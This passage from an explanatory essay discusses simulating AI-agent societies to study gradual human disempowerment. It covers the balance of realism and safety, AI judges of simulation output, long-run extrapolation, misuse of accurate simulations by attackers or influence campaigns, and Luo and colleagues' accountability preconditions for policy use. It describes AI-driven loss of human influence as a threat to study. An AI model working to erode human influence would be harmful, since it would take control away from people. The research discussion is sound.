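Realism can conflict with safety. Agents with internet access and real money would behave more like agents in actual use, but they could do real damage. Researchers can compromise, for example by limiting agents' access and monitoring them closely, or they can study agents that companies have already deployed, though researchers have less control over those. Advocates add that AI agents will deal mostly with one another because they work so fast, so a sealed simulation may lose little realism. That is plausible for simulations of trading but less so for simulations of disempowerment, which depends on how people respond.

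Large simulations produce more text than people can read, so researchers will need AI systems to evaluate it. Better evaluation methods could help people supervise AI elsewhere. But the evaluators can make the same mistakes as the agents. Different models also disagreed widely in the PIMMUR audit about which prompts steered a simulation. People would need to check at least a random sample of the judgements.

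Even a successful experiment may only make researchers slightly more confident that one rule is better than another, without revealing a danger nobody had considered. Advocates accept this but say most research has the same limitation. A small gain in confidence can still be useful if it concerns a decision a government or company is about to make.

The most serious worry is that results from short, simple experiments won't hold over a long and complicated history. Suppose people lose either 1% or 2% of their remaining influence each year. After one year they have 99% or 98% left, a difference that noise in a simulation could easily hide. After 50 years they have 61% or 36%. Advocates expect experiments to become more informative as they grow, and think that for now experiments can grow faster than the society they represent. They accept that researchers may never be able to test some of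 the assumptions that connect experiments to the real society.

Longer runs would help only if the simulation also included changes that happen over decades, such as new laws, new AI models and people who have grown up with AI. A more practical approach is to run many short simulations from different starting points, for example with AI making 10%, 50% or 90% of an institution's decisions. Researchers could then see whether people regain control more easily at some stages than at others, though they would still have to assume how a society moves from one stage to the next.

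### Conditions for use in policy

An accurate simulation could do harm as well as good. Luo and colleagues give the example of a simulated crowd at a large event, which could help organisers plan an evacuation or help an attacker cause the most damage. Similarly, a simulation of immigrants' behaviour could improve public services or help a government find the most effective way to deport people. *IO Factory* (2026) simulates AI-enabled influence campaigns so that researchers can study them, but someone planning a campaign might also use it to find out which messages work. Better validation makes this problem worse because a more accurate simulation is also more useful to manipulators.

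Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions for using simulations of whole societies in policy:

- Officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral. Past data about these groups partly reflect discriminatory policies, so a simulation can present the results of discrimination as a technical finding. Developers should check it against what members of the group report about their own lives, and state what it leaves out.
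- The people in question should take part. They should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the simulation, and be able to contest the interpretation of its results.
- Someone must be accountable. The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated it. The commissioning body should not control the validation, and people affected by the decision need a formal way to challenge it.

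They also want developers to publish regularly updated reports on how they built and tested each simulation and how governments have used it.

Part of their concern is close to the disempowerment argument. Decisions about who gets public money involve competing values, but a simulation can make them look like technical questions that only its developers can answer. A government that relied on simulations to protect people's influence could instead reduce it by replacing public debate with the output of an AI system.

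The preconditions mainly restrain people who already want to use simulations responsibly. Luo and colleagues think voluntary rules could work because few people so far build these tools or use them for policy. But a hostile government or a secretive campaign could ignore the rules, and full publication could help them copy a simulation. For the most sensitive simulations, developers could give independent evaluators full access and publish the assumptions, test results and known errors without the working system.
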